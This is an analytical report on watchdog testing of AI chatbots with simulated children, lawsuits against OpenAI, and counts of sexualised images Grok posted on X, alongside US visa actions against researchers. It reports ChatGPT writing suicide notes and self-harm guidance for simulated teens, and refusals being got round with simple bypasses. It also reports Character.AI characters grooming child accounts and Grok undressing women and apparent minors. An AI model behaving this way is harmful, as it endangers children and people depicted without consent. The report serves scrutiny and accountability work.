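In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners who were "responsible for, or complicit in" censoring Americans. The examples in the internal memorandum were mostly government acts, such as threatening people with arrest or fining platforms. In December a cable went further, telling consular officers to check skilled-worker visa applicants' work histories for fact-checking, content moderation, "compliance" or "trust and safety", and to try to find applicants with such experience ineligible.

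The EU fined X that same month, and Rubio called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people". One of his officials cited the fine in recommending that he declare two permanent US residents deportable, and on 19 December he did so for Imran Ahmed, the British chief executive of CCDH. Four days later he barred Ahmed and four Europeans from the country. The four were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner and the only one of the five who had ever had the power to regulate a platform; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for the risk of disinformation; and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

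Ahmed lives in Washington and says his wife and child are American citizens. He sued on 24 December, and early the next morning a judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him. On 8 September 2026 Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the case. According to Singh and Raymond's *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (2026), she said he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them. She kept the order against detaining him in force for five more business days so he could appeal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026) says the group asked her for a longer extension.

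The appeals court ruling was probably the one Sundaram describes in *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention* (2026). It held that Mohsen Mahdawi, a pro-Palestinian activist with permanent residence, should have taken his challenge to an immigration court. Another activist, Mahmoud Khalil, has since asked the Supreme Court to decide whether ordinary federal courts can hear constitutional challenges to immigration detention (Law360, *Khalil Asks Justices To Review His Right To Habeas*). If he wins, people in Ahmed's position may get a hearing.

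The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued over the policy as a whole in March 2026. The government argued that the coalition had suffered no injury. In response, the coalition showed that some members who were not US citizens had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or withheld their contributions from its reports. It had also suspended its in-person events in the United States. On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg accepted that this was an injury to the coalition itself. He reasoned that the coalition could not raise its objections in an immigration court because an organisation has no visa to lose. It could therefore challenge the policy in his court, although two months later that court turned out to be unavailable to the man the policy had harmed most.

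Boasberg suspended the policy for everyone, not just the coalition's members, while the case continues. But he did not rule on any individual's visa or deportation, so his order did not settle Ahmed's case.

### Do these groups organise censorship?

Rubio accused the five of having "led organized efforts to coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress" opinions they disliked. Part of this is true. CCDH has urged platforms to remove particular people and has urged advertisers to leave X, and its planning notes, leaked in 2024, listed "Kill Musk's Twitter" as a priority. A poor rating from NewsGuard can cost a website money. People affected by these campaigns and ratings may well feel that a small group of activists is deciding who gets heard.

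The claim that watchdog groups "coerce" platforms is weak, because a group can embarrass a platform or persuade its advertisers to leave, but it cannot fine the company or arrest its staff. A government can do both, and it could be censorship in the legal sense if officials used a private group to pass on their threats. Courts have looked for evidence of this and so far have not found it.

When Boasberg asked whom the policy covered, the government's lawyers said that it applied only to people who helped foreign governments to censor, and that someone who merely argued for content moderation "has nothing to fear". He asked how the researchers and campaigners on Rubio's list fitted that description. The lawyers replied that they did not have the full facts and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five cases. He concluded that the government "presses its enforcement thumb against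 one side of the scale", because a foreigner who wanted less moderation had no reason to worry. He accepted that the United States may act against foreign officials who use their powers to silence Americans. His preliminary ruling found only that the coalition is likely to win.

During the 2020 American election, the Election Integrity Partnership, a project led by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington, logged rumours about voting and reported some posts to platforms. In 2023 America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Stephen Miller, sued the researchers on behalf of Jim Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist. The complaint called the researchers' work "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history".

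Judge Terry Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026, after letting the plaintiffs search the researchers' records and question them. He was hardly biased towards the researchers, having ordered much of the federal government in 2023 to stop pressing platforms to remove posts, an order the Supreme Court later overturned. The search had "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for concluding that the projects had coerced a platform to censor the plaintiffs, according to a passage DiResta quotes in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026).

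Renée DiResta was one of the defendants, and her account is angry but specific. Hines's pages appeared in a single log entry, which an analyst had marked as outside the project's scope. The Gateway Pundit appeared in 19 entries, some of which the researchers reported to platforms. In one case Facebook had labelled the post hours before the report arrived. The researchers intended to influence platforms and sometimes did, but DiResta says that platforms took no action on about two-thirds of the posts the project reported, and mostly added a label when they did act.

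A House subcommittee had also subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, on the theory that its research was censorship. Stanford spent millions of dollars on the legal defence, DiResta writes, but the observatory lost its funding and leaders and wound down in 2024, two years before Judge Doughty found no evidence against it.

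## Tests of chatbots with simulated child users

In the summer of 2025, staff at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which X had sued over its research, posed as 13-year-olds and recorded how OpenAI's ChatGPT answered questions about self-harm, dieting and drugs. Child-safety groups have a particular reason to simulate users, because it would be wrong to ask a suicidal child to test a chatbot. Fifteen months later, Oregon was using findings from such tests in a lawsuit seeking more than $2 billion.

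### Three invented 13-year-olds

For CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three fictional American children. Bridget was depressed and thinking about suicide, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad hoped to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each child and spent up to two hours entering them. They also asked the follow-up questions ChatGPT suggested if they thought the answer might be harmful.

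Within two minutes, ChatGPT told Bridget how to cut herself "safely", and by 72 minutes it had written suicide notes for her. It gave Sophie a dangerously restrictive diet plan in 20 minutes and Brad a plan for getting drunk in two minutes. It refused some requests, but the researchers found simple ways around the refusals. OpenAI did not verify the children's ages or ask for evidence of parental consent, although its terms required consent for anyone under 18. KIRO Newsradio, a Seattle station, ran its own test and confirmed some of CCDH's claims, according to KIRO 7's *Tech Talk*.

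The best-known figure came from a separate test, in which the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the interface that software uses, and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. Those requests did not come from a child's account, so only the wording could indicate that the user was a child. Education Week confused the two tests, reporting that the case studies had produced the 1,200 replies. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) made this mistake easy to make by stating that the group had "repeated each test 20 times using the API", when it had repeated only the prompts and not the conversations.

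The confusion may have made ChatGPT look safer than it was. In the conversations with the three invented children, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer. Through the API, only 36 did, even though each was sent 20 times. CCDH suspected that hidden instructions in the consumer app made the model more compliant. The earlier messages in the conversations and the researchers' persistence could also explain the gap.

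A later audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research centre, found the opposite, that ChatGPT's app was safer than its API. The app and the API were running different models, so the auditors could not tell whether the app's extra protections explained the result. A group that wants to know what children see has to test the app, although the API is much cheaper to test in bulk.

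### What a harmful rate measures

CCDH called its results "reproducible, statistically significant, and easy to elicit". They were certainly reproducible. Through the API, 36 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful reply at least once, and CCDH judged 638 of the 720 replies to those prompts harmful, or 89%. The other 24 prompts never produced a harmful reply. The model therefore behaved much the same way each time it received a given prompt, so the 1,200 replies provide little more evidence than one reply to each prompt would.

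The 53% therefore depends mostly on which prompts CCDH chose. The rate would have been 89% without the 24 prompts that never produced a harmful response, and 38% with another 24 like them. Some prompts asked for plainly dangerous help, while others, such as questions about the best foods for stress and whether picking at skin slows healing, have ordinary answers. CCDH based the prompts on research and on what vulnerable teenagers discuss online. That is a sensible way to look for faults, but the prompts aren't a sample of what teenagers ask ChatGPT.

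To estimate how often children get harmful replies in real use, researchers need to know how often children make each kind of request and how often the chatbot fails when they do. CCDH measured something like the second. If, for example, one teenage conversation in 1,000 included such a request and ChatGPT failed half the time, one conversation in 2,000 would contain a harmful reply. Only OpenAI has the records to replace the hypothetical one in 1,000 with a real number. A chatbot that writes a suicide note for a 13-year-old has a serious fault even if this happens rarely, and a very low rate could still affect many children because OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users.

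CCDH's own researchers judged replies harmful if they "could result in injury or unsafe behavior". A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. This should catch careless mistakes, but all the scorers worked for a group campaigning for tighter regulation. They could also label a reply harmful even if it included a warning, and a doctor might have judged some of those replies differently. CCDH could have answered much of this criticism by giving a few hundred replies to outside clinicians who did not know which model had written them.

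It is unclear how much danger a chatbot adds, since much of the same information is available through a search engine. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, replied that ChatGPT turns that information into "a bespoke plan for the individual", as quoted in Newser's *Watchdog Slams 'Ineffective' ChatGPT Guardrails for Teens*. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates films, games and apps for parents, told the Associated Press that chatbots are "fundamentally designed to feel human", according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Both points are plausible, and a personalised suicide note is hard to find by searching. But CCDH did not put its prompts to a search engine, so it had no figure for the added risk.

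OpenAI told reporters that it was still working on how ChatGPT could "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations", according to Newser. It released a new default model, GPT-5, the day after CCDH published, so the version in the report was already being replaced. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls. CCDH was not the only source of pressure, because in late August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, had sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), published that October, OpenAI said it was building a system to predict which users were under 18 and move them automatically to a more protected version.

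### Testing ChatGPT for Teens against OpenAI's promises

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters, instructions and features that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI promised alerts to parents about dangerous conversations, a study mode that parents could control, and a chatbot that behaved less like a friend.

Common Sense Media had put ChatGPT through a full set of tests in July and early August. After the launch, it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, testing more than 4,000 prompts in all. This before-and-after design was a clear advance on *Fake Friend*, because any quirks in the choice of prompts affected both rounds equally. It still can't separate the effects of the new teen features from those of OpenAI's other changes to ChatGPT during those weeks. In October, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*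 rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, and Common Sense Media asked OpenAI to stop marketing it.

ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. But it sent parents no alerts when testers discussed these subjects openly on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's. Common Sense Media received only two parent alerts across 450 prompts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026), both on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

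The testers also judged that 201 prompts after the launch called for a crisis or medical resource, such as a hotline. ChatGPT offered one in 74% of these cases and named a crisis hotline in only 23% (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work, Seeks Over $2 Billion*). But it encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult in 94% of cases.

OpenAI said that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. It gave detailed objections to Axios, a news outlet, which Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, set beside the findings:

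- On alerts, OpenAI said that much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.
- On age, it said that its system looks at several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide. Common Sense Media had used accounts registered to adults, and ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13.
- On crisis referrals, it said that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period.
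- On Study Hours, which parents set to make new chats begin in study mode, it said that it had deliberately let teenagers leave the mode.

The objection about alerts is the most serious. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations. But an account with weeks of history has also had time to finish linking, so the results fit OpenAI's explanation as well. Linking new accounts, leaving them unused for a few days and then repeating the test could settle the matter. If OpenAI is right, parents still need to know that they will go without alerts for several hours after setting them up.

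OpenAI's other answers are weaker. An increase in hotline messages does not show how often ChatGPT left one out when a child needed it, and outsiders can't inspect the data. Two weeks may be a reasonable time to guess the age of a user who never mentions it, but the wait is harder to justify when the user has said "I'm 13" and the chatbot has acknowledged it. The dispute over Study Hours is about what parents would expect the feature to do. OpenAI may have good educational reasons for letting teenagers leave, but then it shouldn't market the feature as a control.

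Common Sense Media checked whether OpenAI had kept its promises about ChatGPT, much as the Center for Media Education had compared stations' claims about *The Jetsons* with the cartoon. One clear failure can disprove a promise, so the group did not need to know how many teenagers discuss suicide with ChatGPT, which hand-picked failures could not have shown. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, Dupré (2026) reports that Torney described the assessment in these terms. He listed three things that parents would take from the announcement: the chatbot would tell them if their child was in trouble, would not act like a friend, and would not simply do the homework.

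This method depends on the exact wording of the promise. OpenAI's help pages offer parents "safety notifications in limited high-risk situations". The word "limited" leaves room for dispute, but the company would have trouble arguing that it excludes a 13-year-old who openly discusses suicidal thoughts.

CCDH also used this method in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, in which a simulated 13-year-old girl in Dublin reported harmful replies through OpenAI's web form under the EU's Digital Services Act. Twenty reports is a small number, but scoring the test only required checking whether OpenAI had responded to each one.

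### The second CCDH report

On 23 November 2026 the group published *Safety Not Found*, a test of OpenAI's promises about parental alerts, self-harm safeguards and age-appropriate behaviour. The group judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children harmful, and 82% when it used simple bypass techniques. ChatGPT also failed to notify parents in almost all cases and wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old. These results come from Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises the group's press release but doesn't give the number of prompts or the scoring method.

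Newsroom America calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm. It used that name again in December, in *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026), but in early October it was still writing "Digital Hate". The group may have changed its name that autumn, or the site may have repeated a mistake. Both names shorten to CCDH, and Ahmed still runs the group.

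The fall from 53% to 41% may not be progress, because the 53% came from API requests and the 41% from simulated children, and a different mix of prompts could by itself produce a fall of that size. The rise from 41% to 82% is more informative if CCDH used the same requests with and without the bypasses. It would mean that many of the refusals disappeared when the simulated child tried again in a slightly different way, as real children do.

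The 41% is also hard to reconcile with Common Sense Media's finding, published less than seven weeks earlier, that ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI may have changed the product between the two sets of tests, but more probably the groups used different prompts and defined "harmful" differently. A parent who reads both reports can't easily tell whether ChatGPT usually refuses dangerous requests. Both groups found that it seldom alerted parents, a result that depends much less on judgement.

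### Character.AI and an AI teddy bear

Other advocacy groups ran similar tests in 2025, and the companies they tested made larger changes than OpenAI did after *Fake Friend*. In September, the children's advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative published the results of 50 hours of conversation between Character.AI characters and adults using accounts registered to children. The testers logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and 296 of these involved grooming or sexual exploitation.

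A rate per hour of staged conversation depends on what the testers chose to talk about, as CCDH's percentage does. But adult characters should never make sexual advances to an account registered to a child, and the group published examples that readers could judge.

In late October 2025 Character.AI, which had many young users, announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. The report probably contributed to the decision, but the company was also facing lawsuits from bereaved parents and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. In December, reporters from the CBS programme *60 Minutes* repeated some of the tests and found that users could still easily reach the adult version by lying about their age. A year later, when the company was in bankruptcy, forty attorneys general were still calling the restrictions incomplete.

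In November 2025, US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published an annual report on dangerous toys for decades, tested several toys with built-in chatbots. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Within days, OpenAI cut off FoloToy for breaking its rules, and FoloToy took its products off sale.

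OpenAI was the kind of business partner that can press a company to change, and it acted faster over a small customer's toy than it had over its own chatbot. FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of rigorous review. That review is weak evidence that the problem was fixed, since it lasted only a week and was done by the company that had missed the problem. PIRG tested more toys in December and found another, an AI rabbit, that would discuss sexual practices, so the fault was not confined to one manufacturer.

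### Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 17 November 2026 Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI in the Multnomah County Circuit Court for at least $2.035 billion. Florida had sued the company in June, and *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that eight more states sued in October. Seven of those eight had Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Rayfield is a Democrat, so it would be hard to dismiss the cases as partisan.

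Oregon accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children when the company knew otherwise. The state's Department of Justice said when announcing the case that "multiple studies" had shown ChatGPT exposing children to harmful messages about suicide and eating disorders (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Megaw reports that the complaint cites Common Sense Media's tests of age detection. The state also alleges that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide or self-harm, and that users could easily bypass its safeguards (OPB, 2026, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*). CCDH says that *Fake Friend* is helping Oregon's case. *Safety Not Found* came out six days too late to be included in the original complaint.

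Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit. That makes the tests more important, because they give the state evidence about the product without having to start from one child's death. They also suit a consumer protection claim, because Oregon has to prove that OpenAI made a false or misleading claim about its product, and a test can show whether the product does what the company promised. Florida has a harder task. Its Attorney General's complaint blames OpenAI's misrepresentations for mass shootings and suicides, so the state will have to connect what the company told the public with what particular people went on to do.

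Even so, Oregon can't win with a watchdog's report alone. A group may publish its best examples and summarise the rest, but OpenAI's lawyers can demand every prompt and reply, including the refusals. If the state wants to rely on a group's results as true, it will normally need a witness who can explain how the testers set up the accounts, show that the records are complete, and answer hostile questions about the scoring. An expert who calls a reply harmful must defend the standard used to judge it. The state may find it easier to rerun the tests itself, with lawyers and clinicians involved from the start.

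The state must also match each test to a claim OpenAI was making at the time. *Fake Friend* can't show that ChatGPT for Teens is defective, because CCDH did the work a year before the product existed. It may still support Oregon's claim that OpenAI's violations were willful, which under the state's law means that the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law. OpenAI commented on the report in August 2025, so it can hardly say that nobody had warned it, even if some of the report's labels were wrong.

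The damages claim is the hardest part of Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Bridget, Sophie and Brad did not exist, so ChatGPT's replies to them injured nobody. If Oregon proves deception, a judge could order OpenAI to correct its claims or its product, but to collect $2.035 billion in damages the state will need evidence of real losses and of ChatGPT's part in causing them. The sum looks ambitious beside Oregon's share of a settlement that 47 states reached with Meta in August. The Portland Focal's *Oregon AG Sues OpenAI for $2B, Alleging ChatGPT Endangers Kids* (2026) reports that share as $125 million. But the lawsuit also lets the state demand OpenAI's internal records. These could show how often real teenagers had dangerous conversations and how often the alerts failed, which no watchdog has been able to measure.

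OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told The Portland Focal that the company's protections for young people led the industry and that many AI products had none. He said OpenAI wanted to work with states on rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". He may well be right about OpenAI's competitors, but having a safer product than theirs is no defence to the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own. No court had ruled on Oregon's claims by early December.

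### Common Sense Media's ties to OpenAI

Common Sense Media and OpenAI have worked together for years, so OpenAI's lawyers would find it awkward to portray the group as an enemy. In January 2024 the two announced a partnership to write AI guidelines and educational materials for families, and later that year they released a free course on ChatGPT for teachers. The group's Youth AI Safety Institute, which carried out the October assessment, takes money from industry, "including the makers of some of the technologies we evaluate", which creates an obvious risk that those companies will gain influence over its work.

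In October 2025, after California's governor vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on AI and children. OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals into one measure that included age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to support it. Critics, including other child safety advocates, complained that the joint measure was weaker than Common Sense Media's original.

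Common Sense Media defended itself by arguing that two competing measures would confuse voters and that cooperation gave strong protections a better chance of becoming law. The argument is reasonable, since a well-funded opponent can defeat a ballot measure. Broadcasters' critics argued roughly the same thing in the 1970s when they withdrew a petition in return for promises. As in that case, the argument is weak because the group was negotiating with a company that would have to obey the resulting law, on behalf of children and parents who had no say in the terms.

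Common Sense Media says that its institute has "complete editorial independence" and sole responsibility for its standards and evaluations. Its record supports this. Before the ballot deal with OpenAI, Common Sense Media told teenagers not to use the company's video app Sora 2, which it said posed "unacceptable risks". Nine months after the deal, it gave ChatGPT its worst rating, and the head of its institute, Tom Siegel, told Axios that OpenAI's August launch felt like "much more of a marketing announcement". Common Sense Media also asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT, the company's main product, which a captured group would be unlikely to do.

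Harsh ratings don't remove the suspicion, though, because a company might gain more from a critic's help with legislation than from a kind assessment. A bad review embarrasses OpenAI for a few days, while the wording of a state law could determine what it owes injured families for years. The group could reduce the suspicion by listing the institute's corporate funders and the amounts they gave beside each rating, and by publishing the changes it accepted in the ballot text. For now, the best reason to trust its finding on parental alerts is that CCDH, which had no part in the ballot deal, reported the same failure.

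## The count of sexualised images made by Grok

Tests with invented teenagers can show that a chatbot fails, but not how often it fails in real use. In January 2026 outsiders could measure real use of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because it was posting its images publicly on X, which xAI also owned. Users mention Grok's account in a post to ask a question or request an image, and Grok replies from that account.

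### How the images spread

X users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025. In August xAI launched a "spicy mode" for adult images on Grok's own website. The Midas Project, one of the non-profits OpenAI subpoenaed, says it warned xAI that month that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited", according to Deepfake Watch.

On 29 December X gave its users a button for editing any picture on the site. Two days later Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in *The New York Times*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

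Early estimates varied widely. On 31 December Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, saw about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it monitored, according to the news site Indicator. On 2 January Reuters counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis in ten minutes. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours from 5 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, or 112 a minute (Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026)). Demand was growing, but some of the difference was probably because each of them could see a different share of Grok's output.

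### How the groups sampled the images

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud used a Google AI model to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. The model classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, and 81% of those showed women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions, although a sample that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

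In the report, the model classified about 400 images, 2% of the sample, as showing someone aged 18 or under. This is not a count of sexualised images of children, because most of these people were not in minimal attire and the group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. Bouchaud looked through the group and found 30 images (0.15% of the sample) of young women or girls, some of them very young, in bikinis, transparent clothes or similar.

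CCDH published its count on 22 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had made between 29 December and 8 January. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify them and manually checked every image the model classed as showing a child (Red Hot Cyber, *The Grok scandal*, 2026). According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH called a photorealistic image sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation; in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing; or with sexual fluids.

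*The New York Times* published a separate estimate the same day. The newspaper used two AI models, one to find images of women and one to judge whether each image was sexual, and its reporters checked a selection.

| Count | Images examined | Dates | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud (AI Forensics) | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised women | At least 41% |
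| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised adults and children | 65% |

The three results agree more closely than the last column suggests. Bouchaud's figures imply that 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire (81% of 53%), close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH's share is higher at least partly because it also counted men and children. The three teams used different AI models, so a fault in one can't explain all three results.

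### From 20,000 images to three million

Bouchaud gave only percentages because he did not claim that his sample represented all of Grok's output. CCDH could estimate a total because it had a random sample and knew roughly how many images there were altogether.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images in its sample as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. CCDH's published totals imply that Grok made about 4.62 million images in the period, so each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. Multiplying the sample counts by this ratio gives 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

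A different random sample would have given slightly different totals. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* images, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 65% share, this is 0.66 percentage points, or about 31,000 images, giving a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so it is much less precise, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

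The AI model's mistakes matter more than sampling error. Red Hot Cyber reports that the model had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were truly sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the model found. If that score applies to this category, the model made about one mistake for every ten sexualised images it identified correctly. The true total would then be between about 2.7 million, if every mistake was a false alarm, and about 3.3 million, if every mistake was a missed image. The model probably made both kinds of mistake, which partly cancelled out. For the images of children, CCDH's manual check would have removed false alarms but not found images that the model had missed.

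Images that people had already deleted could also be missing. *Asking Grok* (2026), an academic study of Grok's replies on X in the spring of 2025, began with 452,045 replies but ended with only 169,137 complete pairs of request and reply, partly because users had deleted posts or restricted their accounts.

None of this changes the conclusion that Grok made sexualised images on an enormous scale. But CCDH's figure of three million is not a count of nonconsensual images. The group did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether a picture showed a real person, whether that person had consented, or whether the original was already sexualised (The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*).

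The 50,000 posts in Bouchaud's report provide some evidence on consent. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies someone other than the original poster made the request to Grok. But these figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up to Bouchaud's report, describes all 50,000 posts as prompts for images, but the original report found only that at least a quarter were.

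Others have overstated CCDH's figure for children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH's category was broader than most legal definitions of abuse material because it included children in swimwear. Some of the images may well have been illegal, such as one that altered a schoolgirl's selfie to show her in a bikini, but CCDH did not count how many were.

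### Whether the restrictions worked

On 8 January X began letting only paying users request images from Grok's account, though free users could still use the edit button and Grok's separate website and app. On 14 January X said it would no longer let anyone ask the account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

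AI Forensics measured Grok's output on X again on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. Few watchdog groups repeat a measurement so soon after a company says it has fixed something. The fall is good evidence that Grok's behaviour on X had changed, but not that the second restriction was responsible, because X announced that restriction only as the new sample was ending. The share of images made by paying users had also risen from 22% to virtually all, and these users may have wanted different pictures.

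Neither restriction covered Grok's website and app, where users could make much more explicit images in private. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The group sent images of suspected minors to French regulators. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered the app, the website and the account on X, and rated Grok an "unacceptable" risk. In June, months after X's promise, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

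X was also slow to remove existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on the site, and anyone with the direct link could still open others after the posts were gone.

### What the company said

Musk mostly blamed users, saying on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X later said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. xAI sent some reporters the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies".

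The nearest thing to an apology was a post by the chatbot, quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026): "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." A chatbot can write an apology on request, so the post is poor evidence of what xAI's managers thought or planned.

On 14 January Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". CCDH's count does not directly contradict him, because its definition of sexualised images includes children in bikinis, who are not naked. Bouchaud's report is harder to reconcile with his denial, because it describes Grok complying with a request for an explicit sexual image based on a photograph of a girl who appeared to be a teenager.

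### Who prompted the official action

CCDH published its count too late to have caused most of the early official action. French ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January, the day Bouchaud collected his data. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok the following weekend, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. X had also announced both of its restrictions before CCDH published.

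Victims and journalists deserve most of the credit for the official response. Women had been protesting on X about pictures of themselves, and reporters had collected plenty of examples by the first days of January. AI Forensics published Bouchaud's report on 5 January, early enough to have influenced some later decisions. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI the day after CCDH's count appeared, and the Commission opened a formal investigation three days after that, but officials had probably begun preparing both before the count appeared.

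The official cases have moved slowly. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken the country's privacy law. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in October. Vergnolle calls the Commission's case a "critical stress test" of the Digital Services Act. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the Digital Services Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website and app, so EU law may still leave a gap.

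In mid-January, 28 digital rights, child safety and women's groups asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores, and three Democratic senators made a similar request. Both companies left Grok in place, although their rules forbid such apps and, according to Engadget, they had removed similar ones from other developers. OpenAI had cut off the maker of an AI teddy bear within days, but the toymaker was a small customer, and Musk is a much more powerful person to offend.

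On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon separately sued SpaceX, X and other Musk companies under their consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote Grok and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The companies did not respond to a request for comment on the suits. Both attorneys general are Democrats, as is California's, but the complaint is harder to describe as partisan because 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January.

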